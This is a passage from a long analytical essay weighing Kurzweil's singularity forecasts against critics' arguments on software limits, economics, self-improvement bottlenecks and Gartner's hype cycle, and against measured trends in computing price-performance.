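In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves wrote that extrapolations like Kurzweil's "work until they don't", but their main argument was about software. They claimed that faster hardware only runs existing programs faster, and that writing much smarter programs would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which research had barely begun to provide.

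Allen and Greaves also thought that progress in understanding the brain would slow as research advanced, an effect they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that every closer look at the brain shows more variation in its structure, so that understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more". They didn't expect better scans to solve this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds: a complete anatomical diagram is not enough to simulate flight, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together.

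AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain, duplicating it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045, and that the complexity brake would slow AI research as well as neuroscience. AI Impacts objects that they never measured how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Without at least rough estimates of both, one can infer little from slow progress today about where a field will be in 34 years.

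Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, tried to model such a slowdown mathematically in the collection by Eden and colleagues. They listed the known mental processes, scored a machine on each from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (as good as a person), and added up how far the scores fell short of 1. Machines improve at every process over time, but studying one process often reveals another. In one of their examples, 60% of the processes lead researchers to a new one every five years, and the total shortfall grows for a century even though every score is rising.

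Plebe and Perconti's result depends on how they count. They add each newly discovered process to the shortfall, although the discovery makes the machine no worse and the process was already necessary. They admit that their total is not an absolute measure. If the full list of processes is fixed from the start, each discovery gives researchers one more thing to work on, and the true distance shrinks.

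Kurzweil (2011) published his reply to Allen and Greaves, *Kurzweil responds*, on 19 October. He first complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. He then compared the law of accelerating returns with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly regular, and he thought the same was true of individual inventors and technology as a whole. The comparison is weak because physicists can derive the regularity of a gas from the motion of huge numbers of particles, whereas nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns from the behaviour of researchers, who often face the same obstacle at the same time.

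Kurzweil's argument about the brain was better. Allen and Greaves had treated every neural structure as unique, and he answered that the genome is too small for that, so the design must repeat. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern recognisers. He conceded that experience adds a great deal of information, but said that AI systems can learn from experience too. He also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. He wanted "biologically inspired methods", and said that much of AI had progressed without insight into how the brain does similar things.

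In his reply to Modis the following year, he addressed the related charge that software does not keep up with hardware. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times less. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example refutes any general claim that software stands still, but it comes from a field where the problem is exactly defined and anyone can check the answer, whereas in 2011 nobody could write down what a program for general intelligence had to do.

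The next few years contradicted both sides. Since 2012, engineers have produced the strongest AI systems by training large neural networks on data, without a theory of how the brain thinks. Allen and Greaves were wrong to make such a theory a precondition. They may still be right that neuroscience gets harder as it advances, but this is no longer much help in predicting when machines will match people. Lincoln Cannon had already recognized in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that machine intelligence might not require understanding the brain, though he expected brain scans to make this possible.

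Kurzweil had expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, and as late as 2012 he called progress in that work his "primary thesis". Artificial neural networks borrow the idea of adjustable connections from biology, so he can fairly call them biologically inspired. But that idea was decades old and did not come from the brain scans on which he had based his timetable. The success of training such networks supports his date for human-level machines much better than it supports his reasoning.

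### More researchers for the same growth

Even if progress continues, it may require more and more research effort. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind it. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In farming, medicine and the economy as a whole, they found that research effort also rose while each researcher contributed less to growth.

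This result contradicts Kurzweil's equations. In his model, rising spending speeds up the growth of computing, but in the chip industry, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. The extra researchers only kept the growth rate from falling. This is also a reason to expect a slowdown, since the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever.

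Kurzweil can reply that the exponential did continue, which is all his dates require, and that machines will eventually do the research. The figures support him more than the headline suggests. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled roughly four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count. If computers could take over the research completely, and their number grew in step with the power of chips, research effort would grow much faster than needed to offset the rising difficulty. Those conditions are far from certain, and the calculation ignores the increasing cost of factories. But on these figures, ideas can get harder to find without stopping a feedback loop between machines and research.

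### Cheaper computing and the economy

Kurzweil expected the growth of computing to make the world enormously rich. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes a similar forecast that wealth would grow so much by 2040 that America's debt would look small. It asks whether any of this feels true now that more than half the time from 2005 to 2040 has passed.

The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), had identified the weak point when the book came out. *The singularity and the knife-edge* focused on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a calculation halves every year, falling by a factor of 1,024 in a decade. If the elasticity is 1.2, spending on computing quadruples over the decade. If it is 0.8, people buy 256 times as many calculations but spend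 a quarter as much. If it is exactly 1, spending doesn't change.

If the elasticity is above one, computing becomes an ever larger part of the economy, whose growth rate approaches that of computing. If it is below one, computing's share shrinks towards zero as it gets cheaper, and the economy grows at the pace of other sectors, such as housing, care and haircuts. Kurzweil's forecast implies an elasticity only just above one. He expected spending on computing to rise about tenfold between 2005 and 2030, while the price on his 2001 curve falls by a factor of nearly 60 million. If the falling price alone caused the extra spending, the elasticity is about 1.13, and it is lower still if people also spend more because they have become richer. Quiggin republished his review of the book after seven years, in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), and saw little need to change it.

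In 2015 William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, posed the question more generally by asking how easily information can substitute for ordinary labour and materials. If it substitutes easily, improvements in computing spread through the economy and growth accelerates. If it doesn't, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth. He worked out how each case would appear in economic statistics, tested for those patterns, and concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

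Kurzweil argued in 2001 that such statistics miss much of the progress because they ignore improvements in quality. Speech-recognition software cost $5,000 in 1985 and $50 in 2000, when it could recognize a hundred times as many words. He has a point about measurement, but if people spent little on speech recognition to begin with, even an enormous improvement makes them only slightly richer.

The economic objection is a good answer to the claim that cheaper calculations alone will produce explosive growth, but a weaker one to a forecast of human-level machines. Nordhaus measured how easily computing substitutes for labour. A machine able to do any job a person can do would change that, and past data cannot show what would happen afterwards. Modis also expected demand to run out, as it has for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. He thought computers would end up at least 25 orders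 of magnitude below the 10^50 calculations per second that Kurzweil considers ultimately possible. On Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, a machine at that limit would still have the power of 500 million human brains.

### When machines improve machines

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the idea that self-improving machines will become vastly more intelligent than people at an accelerating pace. He argues that new ideas are getting harder to find and that bottlenecks limit progress. For example, if machines speed up nine tenths of AI research without limit but cannot speed up the rest, research becomes at most ten times faster. He also argues that physical and financial constraints will matter more as chip components approach the size of atoms and factories become more expensive.

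Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The largest chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware led to only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

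*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, explains why such comparisons are hard to interpret. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a computer's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating that opponent therefore rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much each gain speeds up the next round of research, which a chess rating does not capture.

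The Forethought paper describes diminishing returns with an equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L the amount of research labour and δ a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work, and β is above zero when ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if A is the efficiency of AI systems that do the research themselves, L grows with A, and the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. People can measure λ and β only roughly, and according to the paper, returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether growth will eventually explode.

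In the paper's forecast, limits take effect in stages. Growth starts at the pace that human researchers can sustain, then speeds up as machines shorten each cycle of improvement. Some steps cannot be shortened much, and improving chipmaking equipment can take decades, so growth settles into a faster exponential. Finally it levels off as an S-curve, possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, because the data, the chips or the design of the first system may reach their limits earlier.

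Thorstad's objections are strong against unlimited self-improvement, but Kurzweil claims less than that. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that he did not mean a point of infinity. He reached his date of 2045 by extending a hardware trend, without assuming that self-improving machines would speed it up. A limited acceleration could still be drastic. If machines made AI research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, a decade of progress would take a year, which unaided people would find very hard to follow.

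### Computing and understanding

The philosopher John Searle raised a different kind of objection in his review of Kurzweil's 1999 book, arguing that a computer understands nothing, however well it performs, because it only follows rules for manipulating symbols. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following such rules, without understanding any of the answers. Kurzweil replied that the person is only one component, like a single neuron, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system.

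Searle's argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so it cannot show that a machine will fail a test, lose at chess or be unable to do research. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 are almost all about performance, and Searle could accept every one. The dispute matters more for how people should treat machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that if machines demanded their rights with originality, humour and wit, people would have to grant them. The dispute matters most for Kurzweil's hope that people will continue their lives as software. If Searle is right, a perfect copy of someone's mind could talk and act exactly as that person did without experiencing anything.

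## The view that expectations for technology overshoot and collapse

Critics who argue from the hype cycle base their case on how investors, journalists and researchers react to new technology, so they don't need to dispute Kurzweil's curves or his account of intelligence.

### Where the hype cycle came from

Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle in 1995, a year after she joined Gartner. According to the author note in Fenn and Raskino's *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, she had worked as a consultant on speech recognition and on knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human experts. Such systems were central to the AI boom of the 1980s, when Kurzweil was selling speech recognition.

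In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino described the pattern she had noticed. Interest in a new technology would rise along with press coverage, then fall, and often the technology would drop out of sight. A year or two later it would start to reappear. He said Fenn was reading *The Lord of the Rings* when she named the phases.

Others had seen the pattern before Fenn. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) credits Howard Fosdick, among others, with observing that hype comes before maturity. The writer David Gerard points out that Fosdick made the observation in passing, in a small magazine and without measurements, and that Gartner's curve does not come from empirical studies either. The curve began as an experienced analyst's impression, and researchers tested it only later.

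Gartner's guide from 2003 gives these signs for each phase:

1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Laboratories have prototypes, but customers can usually buy nothing yet.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the mass media take up the subject, and start-ups use the attention to sell. The first products are expensive and need a lot of adapting. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although Gartner expected the chips inside to end up costing about $5.
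3. Trough of disillusionment: some early trials fail publicly, the press turns negative, and suppliers merge or close. Fewer than 5% of the likely customers have adopted the technology.
4. Slope of enlightenment: suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products, and more companies run trials. Conservative companies still wait.
5. Plateau of productivity: about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology or are doing so, and products work without much adapting.

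The name of the last phase is misleading. Linden and Fenn write that adoption is growing fastest at the start of the plateau. The plateau on Gartner's chart is in people's expectations, so it is not evidence for the limits view.

### Two curves added together

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain the shape as the sum of two curves. Excitement follows a bell-shaped curve, rising quickly and dying away. The maturity of the technology follows an S-curve. Suppose excitement peaks at 10 in year 3, and maturity is halfway to its limit of 6 in year 9:

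| Year | Excitement | Maturity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The sum has the peak, the trough and the later climb of Gartner's chart. The trough appears because excitement has gone before the technology is ready. If maturity reached its halfway point in year 4 instead, the sum would fall from a peak of nearly 12 to about 6 and stay there, with practically no trough. Linden and Fenn give instant messaging and text messages as examples of such technologies, which matured early and spread without much fanfare.

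Nobody can use this sum to calculate when a real trough will end, because excitement and maturity have no common unit. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* notes that Gartner has never published a formula for combining them. Gartner changed the label of the vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations" in 2009, because a technology in the trough can still be very visible through bad press. Raskino defines the axis as people's belief in the future value of the technology. This is closer to what Gartner wants to describe, but it is harder to measure than visibility, which anyone can estimate by counting newspaper articles.

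### What Gartner plots

A typical Gartner chart shows one standard curve with many technologies placed along it, each at the phase analysts think it has reached at the time. In the year before Raskino's interview, Gartner published 90 such charts. They cover kinds of technology, such as mobile commerce, rather than particular products, such as the iPhone. Because the technologies share one curve, the chart does not show how much attention each one gets, and a specialised technology at its peak may get less than a popular one in its trough.

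Analysts also estimate a technology's years to plateau, the time until people understand it well and can adopt it with little risk. In 2003, Linden and Fenn gave two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Raskino spoke of 10 to 30 years. The explanation accompanying Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) describes three to five years as common. These estimates range from two to 30 years, so the model by itself gives hardly any guidance on dates.

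Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position through discussion. They rely mainly on the amount of hype early in the cycle, and on evidence of performance and adoption later. Raskino mentioned share prices, press citations and questions from clients as inputs. One technology can have several positions at once. In 2003, for example, Gartner placed speech recognition on the slope of enlightenment in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers. More recently, Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* placed generative AI in the trough. Generative AI fits Gartner's older description of the cycle poorly, because it had far more users at its peak than the few pilot customers of a typical new technology.

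A technology in the trough may never recover. Raskino estimated that about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn describe several ways a technology can leave the standard path. It can be absorbed into other products, stay on hold for years because too few people want it, or lose to a competitor. "Phoenix" technologies, which in their account include AI, go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. These exceptions make the model more realistic, but they also let Gartner fit it to almost any history after the fact.

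Pitkäranta and Hyvönen prefer to see AI as many techniques, each with its own hype cycle. One is the software agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. In 1996 a researcher warned that companies without agent technology might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but three years later he co-wrote an article admitting that the assumptions had been too optimistic. In December 2024 Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that the earlier failure proves nothing about the new prediction, because computing has changed a great deal since the 1990s. Neural networks also disappointed people several times before they succeeded.

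### Why excitement runs ahead of products

Imitation makes expectations rise steeply. Managers who see competitors adopting a technology may do the same without a clear business case, as CIO Wiki describes for social media between 2007 and 2009 and cloud computing between 2008 and 2010. Journalists add to both the rise and the fall by reporting first what a technology might do and then its failures. Suppliers and their early investors have reason to encourage high hopes, and some of these investors sell their shares near the peak.

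People also mistake demonstrations for finished products. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) explains that engineers in a laboratory choose the problem and know the constraints. Customers, however, have purchasing rules, old equipment, untrained staff and established routines. VideaHealth, which makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, learned that accuracy alone did not sell the product. Dentists were more enthusiastic about the coloured overlays, which they could show to patients reluctant to have a cavity filled. The company had to redesign the product around that reluctance, a problem it could hardly have discovered in the laboratory.

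These mechanisms make a rise and fall of excitement likely for almost anything new and impressive, but they do not explain the recovery. Linden and Fenn write that most technologies follow the cycle because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology", but the recovery depends on the technology. Fenn, quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), said the backlash lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple". The dispute over human-level AI is about whether and when that will happen.

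### Forecasts as promises

Gartner treats expectations mainly as a distorted picture of a technology, but sociologists have studied how expectations also change the technology. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), introduces this approach. Before a product exists, its developers can't point to its benefits, so they have to raise money and recruit people by describing what it will do. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) consider such promises crucial to the momentum of new ventures, for instance in gene therapy.

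On this account, a forecast is partly a promise, and making it can help it come true. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. Suppose engineers say that sharper television will be possible in five years. A government pays for the research, and foreign companies start similar projects because they fear being left behind. The engineers now have to deliver what they had only called possible, because dropping the project would mean losing to foreign competitors. Van Lente studied the worldwide competition over high-definition television as one such case. Nerlich (2017) quotes van Lente and his co-authors calling expectations "performative", meaning that they affect the world as well as describe it.

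Some organisations sell such forecasts. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who studied Gartner closely, call firms like it promissory organisations in *The Business of Expectations*, and a review published by LSE describes the predictions in such markets as potentially self-fulfilling. *Hype Cycles of the Digital Economy*, a study of the Gartner chart as a product, describes how the chart helps buyers decide whether to adopt a technology early or wait. Their decisions can then change the cycle that the chart measures. If enough buyers wait because they see a technology in the trough, its suppliers lose sales and the trough gets deeper, but if they look for bargains there, as Gartner often recommends, it gets shallower. *Hype Not Noise*, also by Pollock and Williams, suggests that hype has become part of the infrastructure of innovation and that it is a mistake to treat it as background noise.

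### Moore's law as a plan

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. To make a better chip, a manufacturer needs new optical equipment, materials and design software, most of it from other companies. Each of those companies will invest in the next generation only if it expects the others to be ready at about the same time, and a shared forecast gives them a date to work towards.

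*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Gordon Moore's companies Fairchild and Intel, describes the law as a tool he designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Because Intel depended on its suppliers to keep pace, Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the technology roadmaps based on it. In a remark reprinted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore said the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

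Moore's law was only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and a decade later he lengthened the period to two years. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions became production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law, but also finds the praise for it odd given its actual record. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the properties of materials limit how fast engineers can learn to shrink circuits, and within those limits the pace also depends on demand and on what influential people announce.

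This raises the question of whether Kurzweil's main trend is a law of technology or the result of an industry's successful plan. In 2001 he responded to an IBM scientist who had called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil answered that Moore's law was one case of the much older pattern in his chart of 49 machines. Nobody in 1920 was following a roadmap for calculators, so planning cannot explain the whole trend. But it may explain part of the regularity since the 1960s, in which case the trend depends on companies continuing to believe that the next generation of chips will pay for itself.

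### Singularity forecasts as promises

A predicted date for human-level AI can work like a roadmap. Investors can use it to judge when to expect a return, and researchers to judge when they might be too late. The money and talent it attracts may bring human-level AI sooner. Kurzweil could welcome this, because it would make his dates more likely to come true. But effort only helps if the goal is achievable, and people who invested because of a date may withdraw their money if it passes without human-level AI.

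In a study of nanotechnology, Selin (2006) treats futures such as Kurzweil's as scripts. She describes the field as saturated with promises and threats from the start. The scripts contradict one another: in one, the technology brings abundance, and in another, tiny machines multiply out of control. Both make the technology look important long before anyone knows what it can do.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises Kurzweil for presenting the law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. A promise carries more weight if it looks like a law of nature, and if the Singularity were inevitable, nobody would need to ask whether companies should build the machines that would bring it about. The sociologists argue that the trend consists of decisions, which people could make differently.

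Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that the work of Kurzweil and Moravec has the same structure as Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world: dissatisfaction with the present, an approaching break in history, and a new world in which people receive purified bodies. Kurzweil offers a mind running on better hardware in place of a resurrected body. Geraci also argued that such visions raise the prestige of AI and robotics and can help researchers get funding. The similarities are stronger in Kurzweil's hopes of immortality than in his tables of computer prices.

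The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise the AI industry more than predictions of a singularity. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that exaggerating what these can do helps companies raise money, replace workers or pay them less, and take other people's data. They also count warnings that AI will destroy humanity as hype, because these make the products seem far more powerful than they are.

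A forecaster's financial interest doesn't settle whether the forecast is true. It is a good reason to distrust a bare assurance, such as a company's account of an unreleased product, but not to ignore evidence that anyone can check, such as Kurzweil's figures for price-performance. Those who warn about hype can have a financial interest too, since Gartner earns money by helping its clients see through it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson is sceptical without relying on motives. He grants that superintelligent machines are possible within a century, but argues that they are less likely than Kurzweil's readers commonly suppose.

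Past disappointment can mislead people too. For the 2016 dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Sam Work interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers and found that the field's history of booms and AI winters was constantly on their minds. Work also mentions a journal editor's 2008 warning that another AI winter might come in the 2010s. That decade instead brought rapid progress and rising investment, which anyone who had avoided AI because of its history would have missed.

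### Kurzweil's own account of hype

Kurzweil accepts that hype cycles happen. His 2005 book briefly describes them, citing railways, the internet, telecommunications and AI. The railway boom of the nineteenth century, for example, ended in widespread bankruptcies. In his account, people first form unrealistic hopes because they do not understand everything a new technology needs to work. They become disillusioned when the results are late, even though use of the technology keeps growing exponentially. A more mature transformation follows years later. He thinks the early hopes are right about the size of the change and wrong only about its timing.

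According to Kurzweil, AI went through a couple of decades of growing enthusiasm, a decade of disillusionment and a decade and a half of solid advance. He expected later technologies to go through this cycle faster because he thought the pace of change was increasing.

Kurzweil's account gets one detail wrong, the claim that growth seems slow until it reaches the "knee" of the exponential curve. An exponential has no knee, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. A technology can, however, cross a threshold of usefulness. Few people will use speech recognition that makes an error in every sentence, but many will after the error rate has halved several more times. That threshold depends on users' needs, so the growth curve alone cannot show when a technology will reach it.

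In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that people overestimate what technology can achieve in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate what it can achieve in the long term because they ignore exponential growth. Others call this observation Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates Amara's version to 1978, although Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, considers the occasion unclear. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar maxim in 1965, about what can be done in one year compared with five or ten.

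A simple calculation shows how both errors can come from the same mistake. Suppose people's hopes for a technology rise by 10 units a year, while its performance starts at 1 and doubles every two years:

| Year | Hopes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 60 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 14 | 140 | 128 |
| 16 | 160 | 256 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,024 |

In year 10, people expect three times the performance they get. The absolute gap is also widest around then, so this is when they are most likely to give up. Performance overtakes their expectations a little over four years later. By year 20 it is five times what they expected, although its growth rate has never changed.

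The example assumes that performance keeps doubling. If it followed an S-curve with a limit of 100 instead, it would reach 24 in year 10, not very different from the 32 that doubling gives, but only 72 in year 16, and it would never catch up with people's hopes. The example also assumes that hopes rise in a straight line, as Kurzweil thinks they naturally do. People who have learned from him to expect exponential growth may overshoot in the long term as well if they choose too short a doubling time.

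Digitopoly explains the second half of Amara's law differently. Thousands of companies and users try things out, build on each other's results and change their habits, and the effects accumulate in ways nobody could have designed. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over the internet, but the music industry changed greatly only after two decades of lawsuits, licensing deals, new devices and subscription services. On this view, the long-term effect of a technology may be enormous, but nobody can forecast what it will be. Kurzweil also expects an enormous effect, but he believes he can calculate when it will come.

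### Where the three views disagree

In the June 2023 article *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here*, Streitfeld (2023) wondered whether the excitement over AI meant that the singularity was arriving or that the hype was out of control. Both could be true of the same decade, since Kurzweil expects hype around a real transformation and Gartner expects some hyped technologies to succeed. The two views still differ on questions that evidence can help answer.

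Kurzweil's argument depends on computing having kept growing at roughly the pace he projected, through good years and bad, because he believes this steady trend continues beneath people's changing hopes. A marked slowdown would support the limits view. It would matter less to the hype-cycle view, whose supporters can accept any amount of growth in computing and still think people expect too much from it.

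Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 show whether he avoids the short-term optimism he describes in others. If he was right about hardware but expected its uses too soon, he made the error that Amara's law predicts, and his 2029 date may be too early for the same reason.

The hype cycle's relevance to AI also depends on how many technologies follow it. If most go through a peak, a trough and a recovery, AI's past disappointments were ordinary and are weak evidence against it. If only a few do, the curve cannot support a prediction about AI in either direction, and critics have to rely on the history of AI itself.

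The present boom is the hardest case to judge because investment, adoption and the abilities of AI systems can rise or fall independently. If AI systems stopped improving, that would weaken Kurzweil's thesis far more than a fall in share prices would.

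## Has computing grown as Kurzweil projected?

Computing has become exponentially cheaper since Kurzweil published his forecasts, but more slowly than he projected. On his fitted curve, $1,000 should buy about 10^17 calculations per second in 2026, but the AI chips on sale provide hundreds of times less for that price. The total computing power used for AI has nevertheless grown faster than the curve, because companies have spent much more on chips.

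### One chip against the curve

Nvidia designed the H100 for training and running neural networks. Companies still bought it in 2025, three years after its release, when it cost about $26,000 by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It can do up to 1,979 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 7.6 × 10^13 per second for each $1,000 of its price. Kurzweil's curve passed that level in 2016 and projects about 1,400 times as much for 2026.

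The answer depends heavily on precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make a calculation cheaper but less exact, and neural networks tolerate rough numbers well. The standard chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds, although most AI training now runs at lower precision. Manufacturers also quote speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that the chip skips numbers that are zero. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, and a commenter noticed that this seems to include a doubling for sparsity. The same $26,000 chip therefore gives several results:

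| What counts as a calculation | Trillions per second | Per second for $1,000 | Year the curve reached this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 67 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 2011 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 2015 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 2017 |

The most generous result is almost 60 times the strictest, but it is only about 1/700 of the curve's value for 2026. The gains from lowering precision are also limited, because designers who have gone from 32 bits to 8 can halve the number of bits only three more times.

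Newer chips provide more computing per dollar. To compare chips that work at different precisions, Epoch AI multiplies their calculations per second by the number of bits. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, provides 2.33 times as much per dollar as the H100, or at most 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000. Google's TPU v6e provides 4.5 × 10^14, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, which excludes the profit an outside buyer would also pay. Even the TPU v6e reaches only about 1/240 of the level on the curve.

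All these prices are for buying a chip. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting it continuously for three years would cost about $52,600, twice the purchase price. A dollar of rent would therefore buy half as much computing as a dollar spent on buying the chip, although the rent also pays for the electricity and the building. But $1,000 would rent 500 of these chips for an hour, which together would do 10^18 calculations per second, nine times the curve's value for 2026. Kurzweil's chart is about machines that people buy and keep, so the purchase price is the fairer comparison.

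Two other corrections favour him. His constant dollars are probably those of around 2000, when $1,000 bought what nearly $1,900 bought in 2025. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that in the year to January 2024 Nvidia took in $61 billion for products that cost it $17 billion to make, so selling at cost would have improved price-performance about 3.6 times. With both corrections, the GB300 would still be about 90 times below the curve. Epoch AI's prices also leave out the server around the chip, which makes the hardware look cheaper than it is.

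Kurzweil expected neural-network calculations to cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. The low-precision figures already include that saving because they come from circuits that engineers built for neural networks. Multiplying the H100's 32-bit figure by 100 instead gives 2.6 × 10^14, which is hardly any closer to his projection.

Kurzweil's own data also fall short of his projection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The last machine in his 2024 book's data is a Google chip from 2023, the TPU v5e. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds that it falls two orders of magnitude short of that figure.

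### Measured doubling times

Part of the explanation is that Kurzweil fitted his curve at the end of an unusually fast period. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a 2001 study by the economist William Nordhaus, covering a century and a half, found that the price-performance of computing had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 on, so the doubling time fell from more than 2.6 years to 1.2. Kurzweil's curve treats that speed-up as part of a permanent acceleration, but Nordhaus's figures fit a temporary speed-up lasting two decades just as well.

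Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022, using standard test programs to measure speed. Their rates for central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, imply doubling times of 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, 3.4 years between 2005 and 2015, and about 21 years after 2015. The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four tests, and the cost of computing rose on one of them. The two tests on which chips score higher for doing many tasks at once give doubling times of six to seven years.

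CPUs began improving more slowly largely because of heat. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so designers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. Once that was no longer true, clock speeds stalled. Designers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that can be split into parts.

Neural networks require many simple calculations that can be done at the same time, so AI researchers moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which work this way. In 2022 Epoch AI compared the prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years overall, every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month. Coyle and Hampton split the same data into two periods and found that GPU progress had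 also slowed, from a doubling every 2.1 years to one every 3.7 years after 2015.

Epoch AI's newer figure is based on the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, weighted by spending. Average performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then almost doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 49%.

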